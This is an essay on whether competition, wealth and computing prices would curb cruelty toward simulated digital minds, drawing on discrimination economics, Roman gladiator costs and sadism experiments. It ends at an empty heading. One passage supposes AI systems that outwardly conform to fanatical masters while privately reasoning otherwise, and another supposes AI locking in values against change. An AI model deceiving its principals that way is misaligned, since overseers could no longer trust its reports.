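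Later deregulation seems to have had similar effects on who starts a business. After 1994, states gradually removed the remaining barriers to branches of out-of-state banks. According to the Cato Institute's *Bank Competition and Entrepreneurial Gaps*, full deregulation reduced the gender gap in entrepreneurship by 40% and the racial gap by 55%.

These studies measure wages and jobs, so they can't show whether prejudiced employers went out of business or simply changed their behaviour. Pager looked directly at whether employers survived. In 2004, she and her colleagues sent teams of three young men (one Black, one white and one Latino) to apply for jobs in New York City with matched fictitious résumés. Of the 139 employers she could later trace, 33 had treated the Black applicant worse. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36% of those employers had closed, compared with 17% of the others.

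Pager does not conclude that discrimination caused the closures. Managers who rely on gut feeling in hiring may also rely on it in investing, in which case the discrimination would be a symptom of bad management. Nearly two-thirds of the discriminating employers survived the six years, which included a severe recession.

The best evidence that firms adapt comes from Austrian start-ups. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2009) found that start-ups with unusually few women for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than those with a typical share. The highly discriminatory firms that survived hired more women over time. Competition can thus reduce costly behaviour without removing the people who prefer it. Becker likewise expected competition to make it harder for employers to act on their prejudice, not to make them less prejudiced. A sadist under similar pressure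 might stop paying to simulate suffering and start again when the pressure eased.

### Why costly tastes persist

Some nineteenth-century supporters of free markets expected competition to eliminate most economic discrimination and hatred. Becker noted that it had not, and it still hasn't. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the gap varied widely between companies. Companies with larger gaps tended to be less profitable, as Becker would predict, but they were still among the largest employers in the country.

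One reason is that people in real markets act more slowly and with less information than those in Becker's model. Workers take time to find employers who would treat them fairly. Lang and Lehmann (2011), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, review models in which this difficulty lets prejudice lower wages even when strong prejudice is not widespread. Employers also recruit through segregated social networks and find it expensive to replace their staff. Becker also mentions businesses and workers in several countries who persuaded their governments to protect them from the "unfair" competition of minorities.

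Discrimination can also cost an employer nothing. If the law or a union keeps minority workers' wages from falling below everyone else's, an employer loses no money by turning them away, so Becker expected more discrimination. Idle computers likewise make cruelty more likely, because using them costs their owners so little.

Customers' prejudices are even harder for competition to remove. *Discrimination, Taste For*, another encyclopedia article, points out that a customer who willingly pays for a prejudice faces no market discipline. If diners pay extra to be served by white waiters, a restaurant that hires only white waiters may be as profitable as any other.

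Sadism resembles a customer's prejudice more than an employer's. Becker's employer satisfies the prejudice by running the business badly, but a sadist can run a business well and spend the profits on renting computers. This gives competitors no more advantage than if the owner had bought a yacht. The company that rents out the computers doesn't lose money either, since the sadist pays like any other customer, unless other customers find out and leave.

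Competition between firms removes cruelty only when the cruelty raises a firm's costs. If owners pay for cruelty out of their own income, the claim that competition eliminates it depends on a slower process, in which people who spend their income accumulate less wealth than people who reinvest it.

### How quickly waste reduces an actor's share

Two hypothetical actors, such as companies, states or AI systems, start with equal resources. Each would grow by 10% a year if it reinvested all its gains. The first does so. The second spends 1% of its gains on cruelty and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 9.9% a year. After a century, the second is about 9% smaller than the first.

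If full reinvestment gives an annual growth rate of *g*, then after *t* years an actor that diverts a fraction *d* of its gains is ((1 + *g*(1 − *d*)) / (1 + *g*))ᵗ times the size of a rival that diverts nothing.

| Share of gains spent on cruelty | Yearly growth | Size after a century, relative to the rival | Years until it is half the rival's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 91% | 762 |
| 10% | 9% | 40% | 76 |
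| 50% | 5% | 1% | 15 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.007% | 7 |

*Both actors start at the same size, and the rival grows by 10% a year.*

An actor that spends all its gains on cruelty soon becomes insignificant compared with its rivals. One that spends 10% loses a lot of ground within a human lifetime, but one that spends 1% could remain a major power for centuries. A rival has to double in size about a hundred times before the 1% spender falls to half the rival's size. Faster growth would shorten that time in years but wouldn't change the number of doublings.

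An actor can also lose ground to a rival while still growing. After a century, the 1% spender and its yearly budget for cruelty are both about 12,600 times their original size, and its share of the two actors' combined resources has fallen only from 50% to just under 48%. The 10% spender has lost far more ground, but it still spends over four times as much on cruelty each year as the 1% spender. The 1% spender's cruelty budget would not exceed the 10% spender's until about year 280.

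A patient sadist would not fall behind. Suppose a third actor cares only about causing as much suffering as possible, and reinvests everything for a century. It grows exactly as fast as the actor that never wanted to hurt anyone, and ends with nearly 13,800 times its original resources. If it then spends them all and prices have stayed the same, it can buy about a hundred times as much cruelty as the 1% spender bought over the whole century. Competition would select strongly for this kind of patience, and would not put the sadist at a disadvantage until the spending began. By then, the sadist may have no rivals left that could take advantage.

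A small amount of waste would matter more where profit margins are thin or only one competitor can win. In an industry where profits are 2% of sales, a firm that wastes 1% of its sales loses half its profit. If margins fall to half a per cent, the same waste makes the firm unprofitable. In a war or a race to develop a decisive weapon, a small handicap could lead to total defeat. But even evenly matched rivals probably differ by more than 1% in luck, leadership and location, so small amounts of waste would decide few such contests.

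### Where selection stops

The growth example gives selection unlimited time and room to work, but both would run out if expansion ended. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶. Energy use can therefore double about 44 times before it reaches the Sun's entire output, which would take some 320 years at 10% a year. By then, the actor that spends 1% of its gains on cruelty would be only about a quarter smaller than its rival. Other stars offer more energy, but nobody can reach them faster than light, so growth of 10% a year could not continue for long after that.

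Once every resource has an owner and nobody can expand, owners can't gain more resources by reinvesting. An owner who can keep what it has could then spend its whole income on cruelty without losing anything to competitors. The patient sadist could do the same and would have more to spend.

A monopoly has a similar effect within a single market. As Black explains, Becker expected employers with little competition to be able to discriminate indefinitely. The extreme case is a single government that rules the whole world. It could prohibit suffering simulations far more effectively than any market could discourage them. But if its rulers wanted the suffering, they would have no competitors to overtake them.

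Rulers die, however, and their successors often want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost everything people can, could end this kind of change. An institution run by such systems could store a detailed record of its goals digitally, keep many copies and correct any errors. Its AI staff would not age, and it could check them against their original versions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it was strong enough to withstand outside threats.

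Locked-in values would prevent the kind of adjustment that Weber and Zulehner saw in Austrian firms. But a cruel institution with locked-in values could still grow more slowly than its rivals. This slower growth would matter unless the institution was dominant or could defend itself against stronger neighbours.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and co-authors, considers how competition might affect fanatics, the actors most likely to want their enemies to suffer. They define fanatics as people who are completely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. They expect fanatical regimes to lose more often than not. They count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as dictatorships now clearly governed by a fanatical ideology, and these countries together produce about 0.5% of world output.

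Most of the handicaps attributed to fanatics have nothing to do with the cost of cruelty. Fanatics quarrel with possible allies, lose talented people who can leave, and reject evidence that contradicts their doctrine, as when Nazi Germany's hostility to "Jewish physics" held back its nuclear programme. The Islamic State wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of the final battle. In the growth example, such mistakes might lower a regime's growth by several percentage points, while its torture chambers cost very little. If fanatics disappear, the cause may well be bad judgement, which a cruel actor need not have.

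Fanatics can also exempt some activities from their own dogma. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and remained a superpower for decades despite an inefficient economy. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that AI systems serving fanatics might similarly conform to the ideology when talking to their masters while privately reasoning from evidence. They also argue that fanatics may plan further ahead than elected politicians and care more about growth, which would make them more like the patient sadist than the 10% spender.

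North Korea's regime has survived despite falling far behind in economic competition. South Koreans are more than 20 times richer than North Koreans, and the North's economy produces only about $30 billion a year. Yet the regime spends around a quarter of the country's output on its armed forces and nuclear programme, and the damage it could do has helped to deter anyone from removing it.

Althaus and his co-authors think the future may favour defence even more heavily, because of new technology or the distances involved in space colonisation. They also doubt that victims could overthrow such a regime from within. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge fell to foreign armies. A regime that used AI to watch the population and enforce orders would be even harder to overthrow. Other powers might be able to intervene but choose not to, because they respect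 sovereignty or doubt that digital minds matter.

The essay's intermediate scenario is a world of many powers in which fanatics permanently hold a small part of the universe. Even a 1% share could produce astronomical suffering, according to the essay. Competition would have succeeded in this scenario in the sense that others held almost all the resources.

### What unlimited competition would leave

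Suppose none of these limits applied and competition went on indefinitely. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that things people value might not survive. Much of what makes human life worthwhile, such as play, art and idle conversation, takes time and resources. If digital minds could copy themselves freely, those that cut out every unproductive activity might outnumber the rest. In the extreme case, he imagined a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings left to enjoy it.

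The same process would eliminate a sadist who torments people as a hobby. If consciousness disappeared, nobody would be left to suffer. This is the strongest version of the competition premise, but it would prevent torture by also eliminating everything people care about. The growth example suggests that competition would only slowly eliminate hobbies that use few resources, whether cruel or harmless.

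Bostrom suggested that some apparently wasteful activities might survive because they help those who engage in them. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it attracts mates because a weak bird couldn't carry it. Humour, music and dance may have spread among humans as similar displays of ability that are hard to fake. He did not think such displays were sure to last, since future minds might find less wasteful ways to prove their qualities to one another. But competition preserves a display as long as its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. This includes a display of cruelty, if it wins enough obedience or allies for whoever stages it.

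Bostrom proposed a singleton, a single decision-making authority for the whole world, which could restrain evolution before it destroyed what people value. Such an authority would also remove the competitive pressure on its own members. People who hope a world authority will preserve joy therefore can't also count on competition to eliminate cruelty.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *This Is the Dream Time* (2009) that wealth has lately grown so much faster than population that people can keep beliefs and habits that do nothing to help them survive or reproduce. Most of our ancestors lived close to subsistence, and Hanson expects most of our descendants to as well. If he is right, the wasteful behaviour of rich people today is a poor guide to a more crowded future, in which most minds would lack the resources to run another mind just to hurt it.

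Hanson's argument is about the typical individual, but most of a population can live at subsistence while a few wealthy owners collect the rent on land, machines or computers. Those owners could still spend some of their income on cruelty, and the poverty of everyone else might make victims cheaper to obtain.

### When suffering lowers costs

Competition can also favor cruelty. Suppose a developer finds that a painful method of training digital workers raises its growth from 10% a year to 10.1%. After a century, it will be almost 10% larger than a rival that used a painless method. That rival falls behind by nearly as much as the actor in the growth example that spends 1% of its gains on torture, so competition fierce enough to eliminate the torturer would also be fierce enough to eliminate the rival.

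Baumann's incidental s-risks arise in this way, and he gives factory farming as the standard example. Crowding animals together is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat, milk and eggs, so a farmer who gives hens more space has higher costs. That farmer can stay in business only if customers will pay more or the law requires every farmer to provide the same space.

It is uncertain how often suffering will be useful in this way. Althaus and his co-authors point out that the lethal experiments Nazi doctors and Japan's Unit 731 carried out on prisoners did not give either country a large advantage, but they think exploiting digital minds might bring large economic gains. Competition will tend to remove pain if it turns out to be an inefficient way to train or motivate digital minds. But if it is even slightly more efficient than the alternatives, competition will spread it, and the suffering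 minds will be doing the economy's ordinary work.

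## Wealth and symbolic cruelty

An actor far ahead of its rivals can spend some of its resources as it likes without losing its position. Competition does not stop it from spending these spare resources, or slack, on cruelty. How it uses them depends on what it wants and how much it minds the expense, and a richer actor minds any given expense less.

### The same price, a smaller sacrifice

Economists often assume that the value of money to a person, which they call utility, rises with the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility. Someone with 1,000 units of money who spends one loses ln(1,000) − ln(999), or about 0.001 units of utility. Someone with 1,000,000 who spends one loses about 0.000001. When a purchase takes only a small part of the buyer's wealth, the utility lost is roughly the price divided by that wealth.

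Either buyer would use the same machine for the same number of hours and keep it from the same customers. The only difference is how much the money is worth to the buyer.

At the central estimate, simulating a human-like mind for a year costs $25,842. That is about a quarter of the wealth of a person with $100,000. For a person with $1 billion, it is the same share of wealth as $2.58 is for the person with $100,000.

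Suppose that keeping an enemy in torment for a year would be worth 0.0001 of utility to someone. That person would pay for it only if their fortune exceeded about $258 million, so people can start paying for cruelty as they grow rich without becoming any crueller. Because only the price relative to wealth matters, making a person ten times richer has the same effect as making computing ten times cheaper. If both happen, the price relative to wealth falls a hundredfold.

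Real people may not value money logarithmically, but any formula in which extra wealth matters less and less gives a similar result.

### Satiable and linear preferences

The total amount a rich actor spends on cruelty depends on how quickly its other wants are satisfied. Satiable preferences, such as wanting a comfortable house and good health, can be nearly satisfied with modest resources. An actor with linear preferences values each added unit as much as the last. For example, a collector of galaxies with such preferences would care as much about owning the millionth as the first.

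Suppose a ruler has an income of a billion units and wants that cost a million. The ruler has almost no other use for the remaining 999 million, so would give up very little by spending it on cruelty. Renting out the spare machines would only bring in more money that the ruler doesn't need. A passing whim or a cruel friend's request could therefore be enough to start a torture simulation, though a faint distaste for cruelty could also be enough to stop one.

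The economic argument is much stronger for an actor that wants unlimited growth, such as an AI system that values every extra unit of resources equally. This actor could always use another unit for growth, and giving one up is as great a loss when it owns a billion as when it owned a thousand. It would still run cruel simulations if they helped it grow, or if it wanted them more than the growth it gave up.

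Now suppose that the desire to punish is linear. An actor's utility is the logarithm of what it spends on itself, plus 0.000001 for each unit it spends on punishment. When it has 1,000 units, it values one more unit for itself a thousand times as much as a unit of punishment, so it punishes nobody. This remains true until it has a million units. With a billion, it keeps a million for itself and spends the other 99.9% on punishment, because beyond a million it values another unit of punishment more than another unit for itself.

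In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect advanced AI to make the people who decide how society uses its resources millions or even billions of times richer than today's decision-makers. They argue that most resources would go to whichever preferences diminish most slowly. Selfish wants usually run out sooner than altruistic ones, but the preferences that last longest may not be altruistic at all. Someone might want ever more shrines to their own image, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. A desire to see the wicked punished could be just as hard to satisfy.

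Today's billionaires show little sign of such a shift. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that people won't become proportionally more generous as they get richer. It is also weak evidence that they won't start spending heavily on punishment. But the actor in the example spent nothing on punishment until its wealth passed a threshold, and today's billionaires may still be below theirs, since someone with $1 billion is only ten thousand times richer than someone with $100,000.

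### Who paid for the Roman games

Rich Romans had a long history of paying for public violence. Gladiator fights in Rome began at the funerals of nobles, whose families paid for them. Futrell (2006) explains in *The Roman Games* that the funeral had become a pretext by the first century BC, and politicians put on shows years after a relative's death to win elections. The state helped pay for the regular festivals of theatre and chariot racing, but politicians had to cover the whole cost of gladiator shows.

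The historian Polybius, writing about a gladiator show in 160 BC, said a lavish one cost 30 talents or more, which BCcampus' *Costs of Munera and Other Spectacles* converts to 750,000 sesterces. By comparison, a legionary in the second century AD earned 1,200 sesterces a year. Shows in smaller cities cost less, but Chamberland (2001) found in *The Production of Shows in the Cities of the Roman Empire* that gladiators cost far more than other entertainment.

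| Show | Date | Days | Sesterces per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladiators, Carthage | AD 133–138 | 4 | 50,000 |
| Gladiators, Aeclanum | mid-2nd century | 3 | 50,000 |
| Extra day of gladiators, Paestum | late 1st century | 1 | 25,000 |
| Funeral games (theatre or racing), Praeneste | around the reign of Augustus | 5 | 8,000 |
| Boxing, Barcelona | mid-2nd century | 1 | 1,000 |

*Costs recorded in inscriptions outside Rome, from Chamberland.*

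Sponsors of Roman games expected a political return. Julius Caesar presented 320 pairs of gladiators in 65 BC. According to Plutarch, he already owed 1,300 talents, or about 32.5 million sesterces, before he held any office. Plutarch thought Caesar had bought "the greatest place in the world" cheaply. Milo spent three fortunes on shows while seeking the consulship, Rome's highest elected office, but he was exiled for killing a rival and never became consul.

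Refusing to pay for games could also lose a politician an election. In *De officiis*, his treatise on moral duties, Cicero says that Mamercus, a wealthy man, was defeated for the consulship because he had refused to serve as aedile, the official responsible for the games. Cicero thought such shows were vain and soon forgotten, but he advised sensible men to provide them, within their means, if the public demanded them.

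That was easy for the very rich. In Petronius's novel the *Satyricon*, a character looks forward to a show by a man who has just inherited 30 million sesterces. The character says the heir could spend 400,000 without damaging his inheritance, and that his name would live for ever. Spending that much would take 1.3% of the fortune and reduce his utility by about 0.013 in the logarithmic example.

The emperors valued the shows enough to restrict everyone else's. Augustus allowed only two gladiator shows a year in Rome, with at most 120 fighters in each, according to Chamberland. Augustus and his family gave eight shows during his reign, with about 10,000 fighters in all.

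### A decree to make shows cheaper

By the second century, priests of the imperial cult, which worshipped the emperors, had to put on gladiator shows as a condition of office in much of the Roman Empire. Many dreaded the cost. Some citizens of Aphrodisias, in what is now Turkey, told the emperor Hadrian that they couldn't afford the priesthood. He let the city take money from its priests for an aqueduct instead of gladiator shows, and praised the idea. Houston (2021), in *Putting on a Show*, suspects that the city was running out of willing candidates.

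In AD 177 or early 178, the Senate considered a proposal from Marcus Aurelius and his son Commodus to limit what sponsors paid for gladiators. Beggio (2025), in *SC de sumptibus gladiatorum*, says it aimed to contain the cost of shows and curb abuses by the dealers who supplied fighters. In a show costing 30,000 to 60,000 sesterces, a dealer could charge at most 5,000 for a gladiator of the top class. The limit rose with the budget, to 15,000 for the most expensive shows. At least half the fighters had to come from a cheaper group, at 1,000 to 2,000 each, and a convict sentenced to die in the arena could cost at most 600. Historians disagree about whether the prices for trained gladiators were for buying or hiring them.

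The treasury also gave up its tax on the trade, which had taken a quarter to a third of the money. A senator who supported the measure told of a priest in Gaul who had thought his fortune was lost and was preparing an appeal to the emperors. When the priest heard the news, he dropped the appeal and said he looked forward to the job.

This episode partly supports the price premise, because the cost did put sponsors off. But the government wanted to protect the sponsors' fortunes and keep the shows going, so it capped the price of convicts, which made killing them cheaper.

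### When expense is the point

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that wealth brings status only if others can see it, so rich people spend money in visibly wasteful ways, a practice he called conspicuous waste. A handmade silver spoon is no better for eating soup than a cheap machine-made one, but its owner prizes it partly because it cost much more.

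Economists and biologists later developed signalling theory to explain when a costly display is believable. Anyone can claim to be rich, so the claim alone proves little. A display is convincing if it is worth its cost to rich people but not to people pretending to be rich.

Petronius's heir would lose about 0.013 of utility by spending 400,000 sesterces on a show. A man with 800,000 would lose half his fortune, or about 0.69 of utility. If a reputation for great wealth is worth 0.1 to either of them, only the heir will put on the show, and spectators can conclude that he is rich. They could not conclude this from a show costing 40,000, because the poorer man would lose only about 0.05 and would put it on too.

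Roman politics seems to have worked partly in this way. In a passage on the website Ellopos, the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen wrote that voters came to judge candidates for consul by the splendour of their games. He thought nobles paid willingly because the expense kept people who weren't wealthy out of politics. The games were an imperfect signal of wealth, since Caesar paid for his with borrowed money. Cicero warned a younger politician, Curio, that nobody admired the ability to give shows. Futrell takes him to mean that games display a ��person's wealth rather than their merit.

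This explains why sponsors chose something expensive, but not why they chose something cruel. One reason is that killing a trained gladiator was itself wasteful. The jurist Gaius described a contract under which a sponsor paid 20 denarii for each fighter who left the arena unharmed and 1,000 for each one killed or disabled. In the third century, a magistrate at Minturnae, south of Rome, boasted in an inscription of 11 pairs of gladiators over four days and of the 11 men killed. Readers who knew what gladiators cost would have seen this as generous.

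Cruelty can also demonstrate power or ruthlessness without costing much money. The convicts who died in Roman arenas were cheap, and their deaths publicly showed what the state could do to people who defied it.

### What sponsors wanted, and what crowds wanted

A sponsor who bought votes or prestige with a gladiator show didn't necessarily care whether anyone suffered. Many Romans would have accepted the same result at the same price without the suffering, so for them it was at most a means to an end. The citizens of Aphrodisias were happy to give the city water instead. Cicero preferred harbours and aqueducts to shows on principle, and he cited Lucius Philippus, a politician who boasted of reaching the highest offices without giving any entertainments.

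Petronius's character hopes for a fight in which no one runs away and the slaughter happens in the middle, where everyone can see it. He complains about another sponsor whose gladiators were too feeble to entertain. He is fictional, and real spectators also admired skill, but sponsors evidently expected bloodshed to please the crowd.

Sponsors could also create a taste for violent shows. The historian Livy wrote that when King Antiochus IV introduced gladiators to Syria in the second century BC, people unused to such sights found them more terrifying than enjoyable. Antiochus repeated the shows often, sometimes stopping the fights at the first wounds, until the audience came to like them.

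The motive premise is that few actors value suffering enough to pay for it. The Roman sponsors didn't need to value it, because they paid to win the approval of people who enjoyed watching. A society could therefore spend heavily on cruelty even if none of its richest members were cruel, as long as cruelty was popular and the rich competed for popularity.

Still, most rich people today show off by buying yachts and paintings or putting their names on university buildings, and none of them stages fights to the death. The law forbids such fights, but the rich also have other ways to prove their wealth, since any sufficiently expensive object can show it. Romans had alternatives too. The emperor Antoninus Pius praised Vedius Antoninus, a benefactor of Ephesus, for putting up buildings when most donors preferred spectacles and handouts that won them immediate popularity.

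Gladiator shows also ended, after nearly seven centuries. Houston finds that third-century inscriptions generally record fewer fighters, and suggests that the price controls lapsed and costs rose again. If so, expense helped shrink the practice. Christianity turned many Romans against the games, although the historian Thomas Wiedemann argues that Christians did not reject them on humanitarian grounds. A change of religion or fashion can end a cruel display without more sympathy for the victims, but it does not protect other victims and could be reversed.

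### Simulated victims and their audience

A simulated victim would make a poor display of wealth. Killing a gladiator destroyed years of training, whereas the owner of a digital mind could restore it from a copy. Tormenting one for a year would cost about $26,000 at the central estimate, which is too little to impress anyone as a luxury. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost about $26.

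But as the price fell, a sponsor who needed to spend a certain amount to impress people could add victims in proportion. For $10 million, the sponsor could buy 387 years of torment at today's estimated price, or 387,000 years after a thousandfold fall.

Something similar happened in Rome when victims became easier to get. Chamberland counts a show with thirty pairs of gladiators as very large for a provincial city. After conquering Dacia, in modern Romania, the emperor Trajan had so many prisoners and so much plunder that he put on a show lasting 117 days with almost 5,000 pairs. Rulers still had a reason to stage shows despite this abundance, because they could compete over size. The philosopher Seneca, in a passage Bates College provides in translation, had already wished that people would forget an especially bloody show by Pompey, in case some later ruler envied it.

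A Roman audience could see the victims bleed, but spectators at a simulated arena would see only what the organiser chose to show them. Unless they could check whether the fighters had feelings, they would have to trust the organiser that they did.

Many spectators may also not believe that programs can suffer. To them, a simulated massacre would look much like a violent video game and would prove neither ruthlessness nor power. Cruelty to digital minds would shock or frighten only people who thought those minds mattered. A society that believes they matter is more likely to protect them, but torturing them in public could also demonstrate ruthlessness or power there.

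In such a society, a follower who publicly tortured a digital prisoner would lose the trust of decent people, and a violent movement might accept the act as proof of loyalty for that reason. Cheap computing wouldn't weaken the proof, because it would depend on the follower's lost reputation rather than on money spent.

Someone who uses cruelty as a public display has no reason to run torment that no one will ever hear about, but people who enjoy cruelty in private have no such limit. A display might not need many victims either, because a billion people could watch a recording of one. But the Minturnae inscription gave the number of dead to readers who had never seen the fights. A ruler could likewise announce that a million enemies were suffering in a data centre, and if people believed it, nobody would need to watch each victim.

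### A small share of a large budget

Even at their height, the Roman games were a small part of the economy. The Latin text of the decree of AD 177, quoted in *The Cost of Gladiatorial Events in the Black Sea* (Streinu 2023), puts the tax that the treasury gave up at 20 or 30 million sesterces a year. If the tax took a quarter to a third of spending, sponsors were spending between 60 and 120 million. (Streinu gives 60 to 120 million as the tax revenue itself, but that range fits total spending better.) The historians Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen (2009) estimated the empire's yearly output at nearly 20 billion sesterces, so spending on gladiators was roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of output.

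Suppose an intergalactic civilisation was far more restrained and used only 0.01% of its resources to run programs that suffer. That would be like a person who earns $100,000 a year spending $10. A galaxy like the Milky Way emits very roughly 10³⁷ watts of starlight, and 0.01% of that is 10³³ watts. At the central estimate, an H100 can run one human-like mind on about a kilowatt. If the civilisation captured the light of a single galaxy and its computers were no better than today's, 0.01% of that light would power 10³⁰ minds, more than 10²⁰ times the number of people now alive.

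For there to be fewer victims than people alive today, the civilisation would have to keep the share below one part in 10²⁴. In the logarithmic example, spending that share of a fortune lowers utility by about 10⁻²⁴, which is far too little to deter anyone with even a slight wish to spend it.

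## Sadism and entertainment

If a simulation costs almost nothing to run, price won't deter people who want to cause suffering, so it matters how many such people there are. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. He thought that even the worst atrocities were mostly means to other goals or side effects of pursuing them, and that sadists might partly be trying to keep power or signal status. He therefore concluded that the best futures are much more likely than the worst.

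In *On the prospects of longtermism*, a reply published in *Bioethics*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept the asymmetry but reject the optimism, because harming is easier than helping. Any driver could injure dozens of people tomorrow by ploughing into a crowd, but hardly anyone could heal as many. A body or an ecosystem works only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People who put themselves and their families first will therefore often hurt others as a means, as a side effect or by mistake. This could lead to a hellish future even if nobody wanted one.

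This objection to MacAskill has no bearing on gratuitous suffering, since Persson and Savulescu agree that people rarely, and perhaps never, cause harm for its own sake. But if harming is easier than helping, anyone who does want to harm has an advantage. That advantage might shrink with digital minds, because a hell and a paradise of the same size may cost the same to run. It would probably remain for a tormentor who starts with a copy of a healthy mind, since making someone miserable takes less skill than giving them a good life.

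The asymmetry also leaves more room for cruelty than it seems to. MacAskill could be right that people rarely do things because they are bad, and many people might still pay to watch others suffer because they enjoy it. He was also comparing cruel people with kind ones. If a thousand people built paradises for every one who built a hell, the future might be good on balance and still contain an enormous number of victims.

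### Bugs and noise blasts

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people will make an effort to hurt others. In the first of two experiments in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing pill bugs, helping the experimenter to kill them, cleaning toilets or enduring ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder, set beside three live bugs in cups labelled with their names, Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

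Of the students, 26.8% chose to kill the bugs, and the same number chose to help kill them. The killers tended to score highest on a questionnaire with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". Among high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did another job. The experimenters deliberately offered no pleasant job, because most students would have taken it, so the results don't show how many students would seek out bugs to kill. The link between scores and choices was statistically significant only after the experimenters adjusted for gender and fear of bugs.

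In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who they thought was sitting in another room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with white noise for up to five seconds. The opponent always declined to use the noise, so the students had nothing to avenge. Among the 32 who could blast the opponent without doing extra work, those with higher sadism scores tended to choose stronger blasts, and to increase them once they saw that the opponent wouldn't hit back, just as a digital victim couldn't.

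The other 39 students had to work for each blast by counting how often a certain letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense text. Those with higher sadism scores did this more often, with a correlation of 0.40. When Buckels and colleagues controlled for gender and for three related traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism), the link was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and the reported statistics imply that this test covered just 27 of the 39 students. The evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

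### Paying to destroy money

Economists have studied cruelty by letting people destroy each other's money. In Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), 116 people played in groups of four. They first won or lost money by betting, and the experimenters gave extra money to the two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet. Those two then had about £11 each on average, and the other two had about £6. Each player could then give up some of their own money to destroy the others' money, at a rate set for each session of between 2 and 25 pence per pound destroyed.

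In the main sessions, 62.5% of players paid to destroy other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of what they had. But they mostly targeted whoever was richest, and those who had received no gifts cared whether the others had won their money or been given it. Zizzo and Oswald attributed the behaviour to envy and a sense of fairness, not to pleasure in harm.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a game that removed these motives. They paired 40 students at Tilburg University, who earned money by rating magazine advertisements and could expect to earn the same amount as their partners. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings, and neither paid nor gained anything by doing so. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see what had happened, and in 39.4% when random losses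 helped to hide what they had done. Students with low earnings were not noticeably more destructive, which counts against envy as the motive.

Fear is harder to rule out, because the partner could destroy money too. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such experiments, describes several in which the victim could do nothing. In two of these, there was almost no destruction, though it was common in another version of the same two experiments, where either player could strike first. In two others, the destruction rates were 11% and 15.5%.

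| What the experimenters varied | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the other player could also strike (first study) | 0% if not | 77.8% if so |
| Whether the other player could also strike (second study) | 4% if not | about half if so |
| Whether the victim could tell who was responsible | 10% if so | 25.8% if not |
| Whether people decided alone or as part of a group | about 4% alone | about 13% in a group |

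*Share of players who destroyed money, in experiments reviewed by Jeon and Mago.*

Most of the destruction in these games therefore seems to come from fear, envy or the chance to escape blame. But between zero and about a seventh of players will reduce the income of a stranger who is no threat to them. This slightly weakens the motive premise, since "few" might mean one person in ten.

### What small stakes can show

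People who destroy another player's money aren't necessarily sadists. The victim loses a few pounds, and the destroyer never sees a reaction. This is closer to spite, in Buhler's sense, than to sadism. Some players may simply be bored. Jeon and Mago describe one experiment in which players destroyed much less when they had something else to do. Others may want to have some effect, good or bad. In a field experiment in Namibia, 16% of those who destroyed a partner's income also gave above-average amounts to a common fund.

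Jeon and Mago's model of the game separates the pleasure of destroying, however little is destroyed, from a pleasure that grows with the damage. The difference would matter a lot if computing were cheap, because someone who enjoys only the act might be satisfied with one victim, while someone who enjoys the damage would have a reason to add more as the price fell. Most of these experiments limit the possible damage to a small sum, so they can't show how much the second kind of person would do.

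The prices in the experiment were also much lower than the cost of a simulation. Zizzo and Oswald charged at most £1 for every £4 of someone else's money destroyed, while running a human-like mind costs about $71 a day at the central estimate. Nobody knows what share of the people who would pay £1 to annoy a stranger would pay $71 to torture one. The share is probably small, because torture is so much worse than losing money and most people would recoil from it.

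Small samples can easily miss rare people. If one person in a thousand would gladly pay for torture, a study of 71 students would have only a 7% chance of including at least one of them, yet there would be about eight million such people in the world.

These experiments offer a rough measure of how demand for harm responds to price. Zizzo and Oswald estimated that when destroying money became 1% cheaper, players destroyed between 0.07% and 0.9% more of it. If demand for tormented minds behaved the same way, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would multiply the number of victims by between 1.6 and 500. Even that range comes from envious players facing prices of 2 to 25 pence, and it leaves out anyone who would buy cruelty only at a price lower than today's.

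### Players and chatbot users

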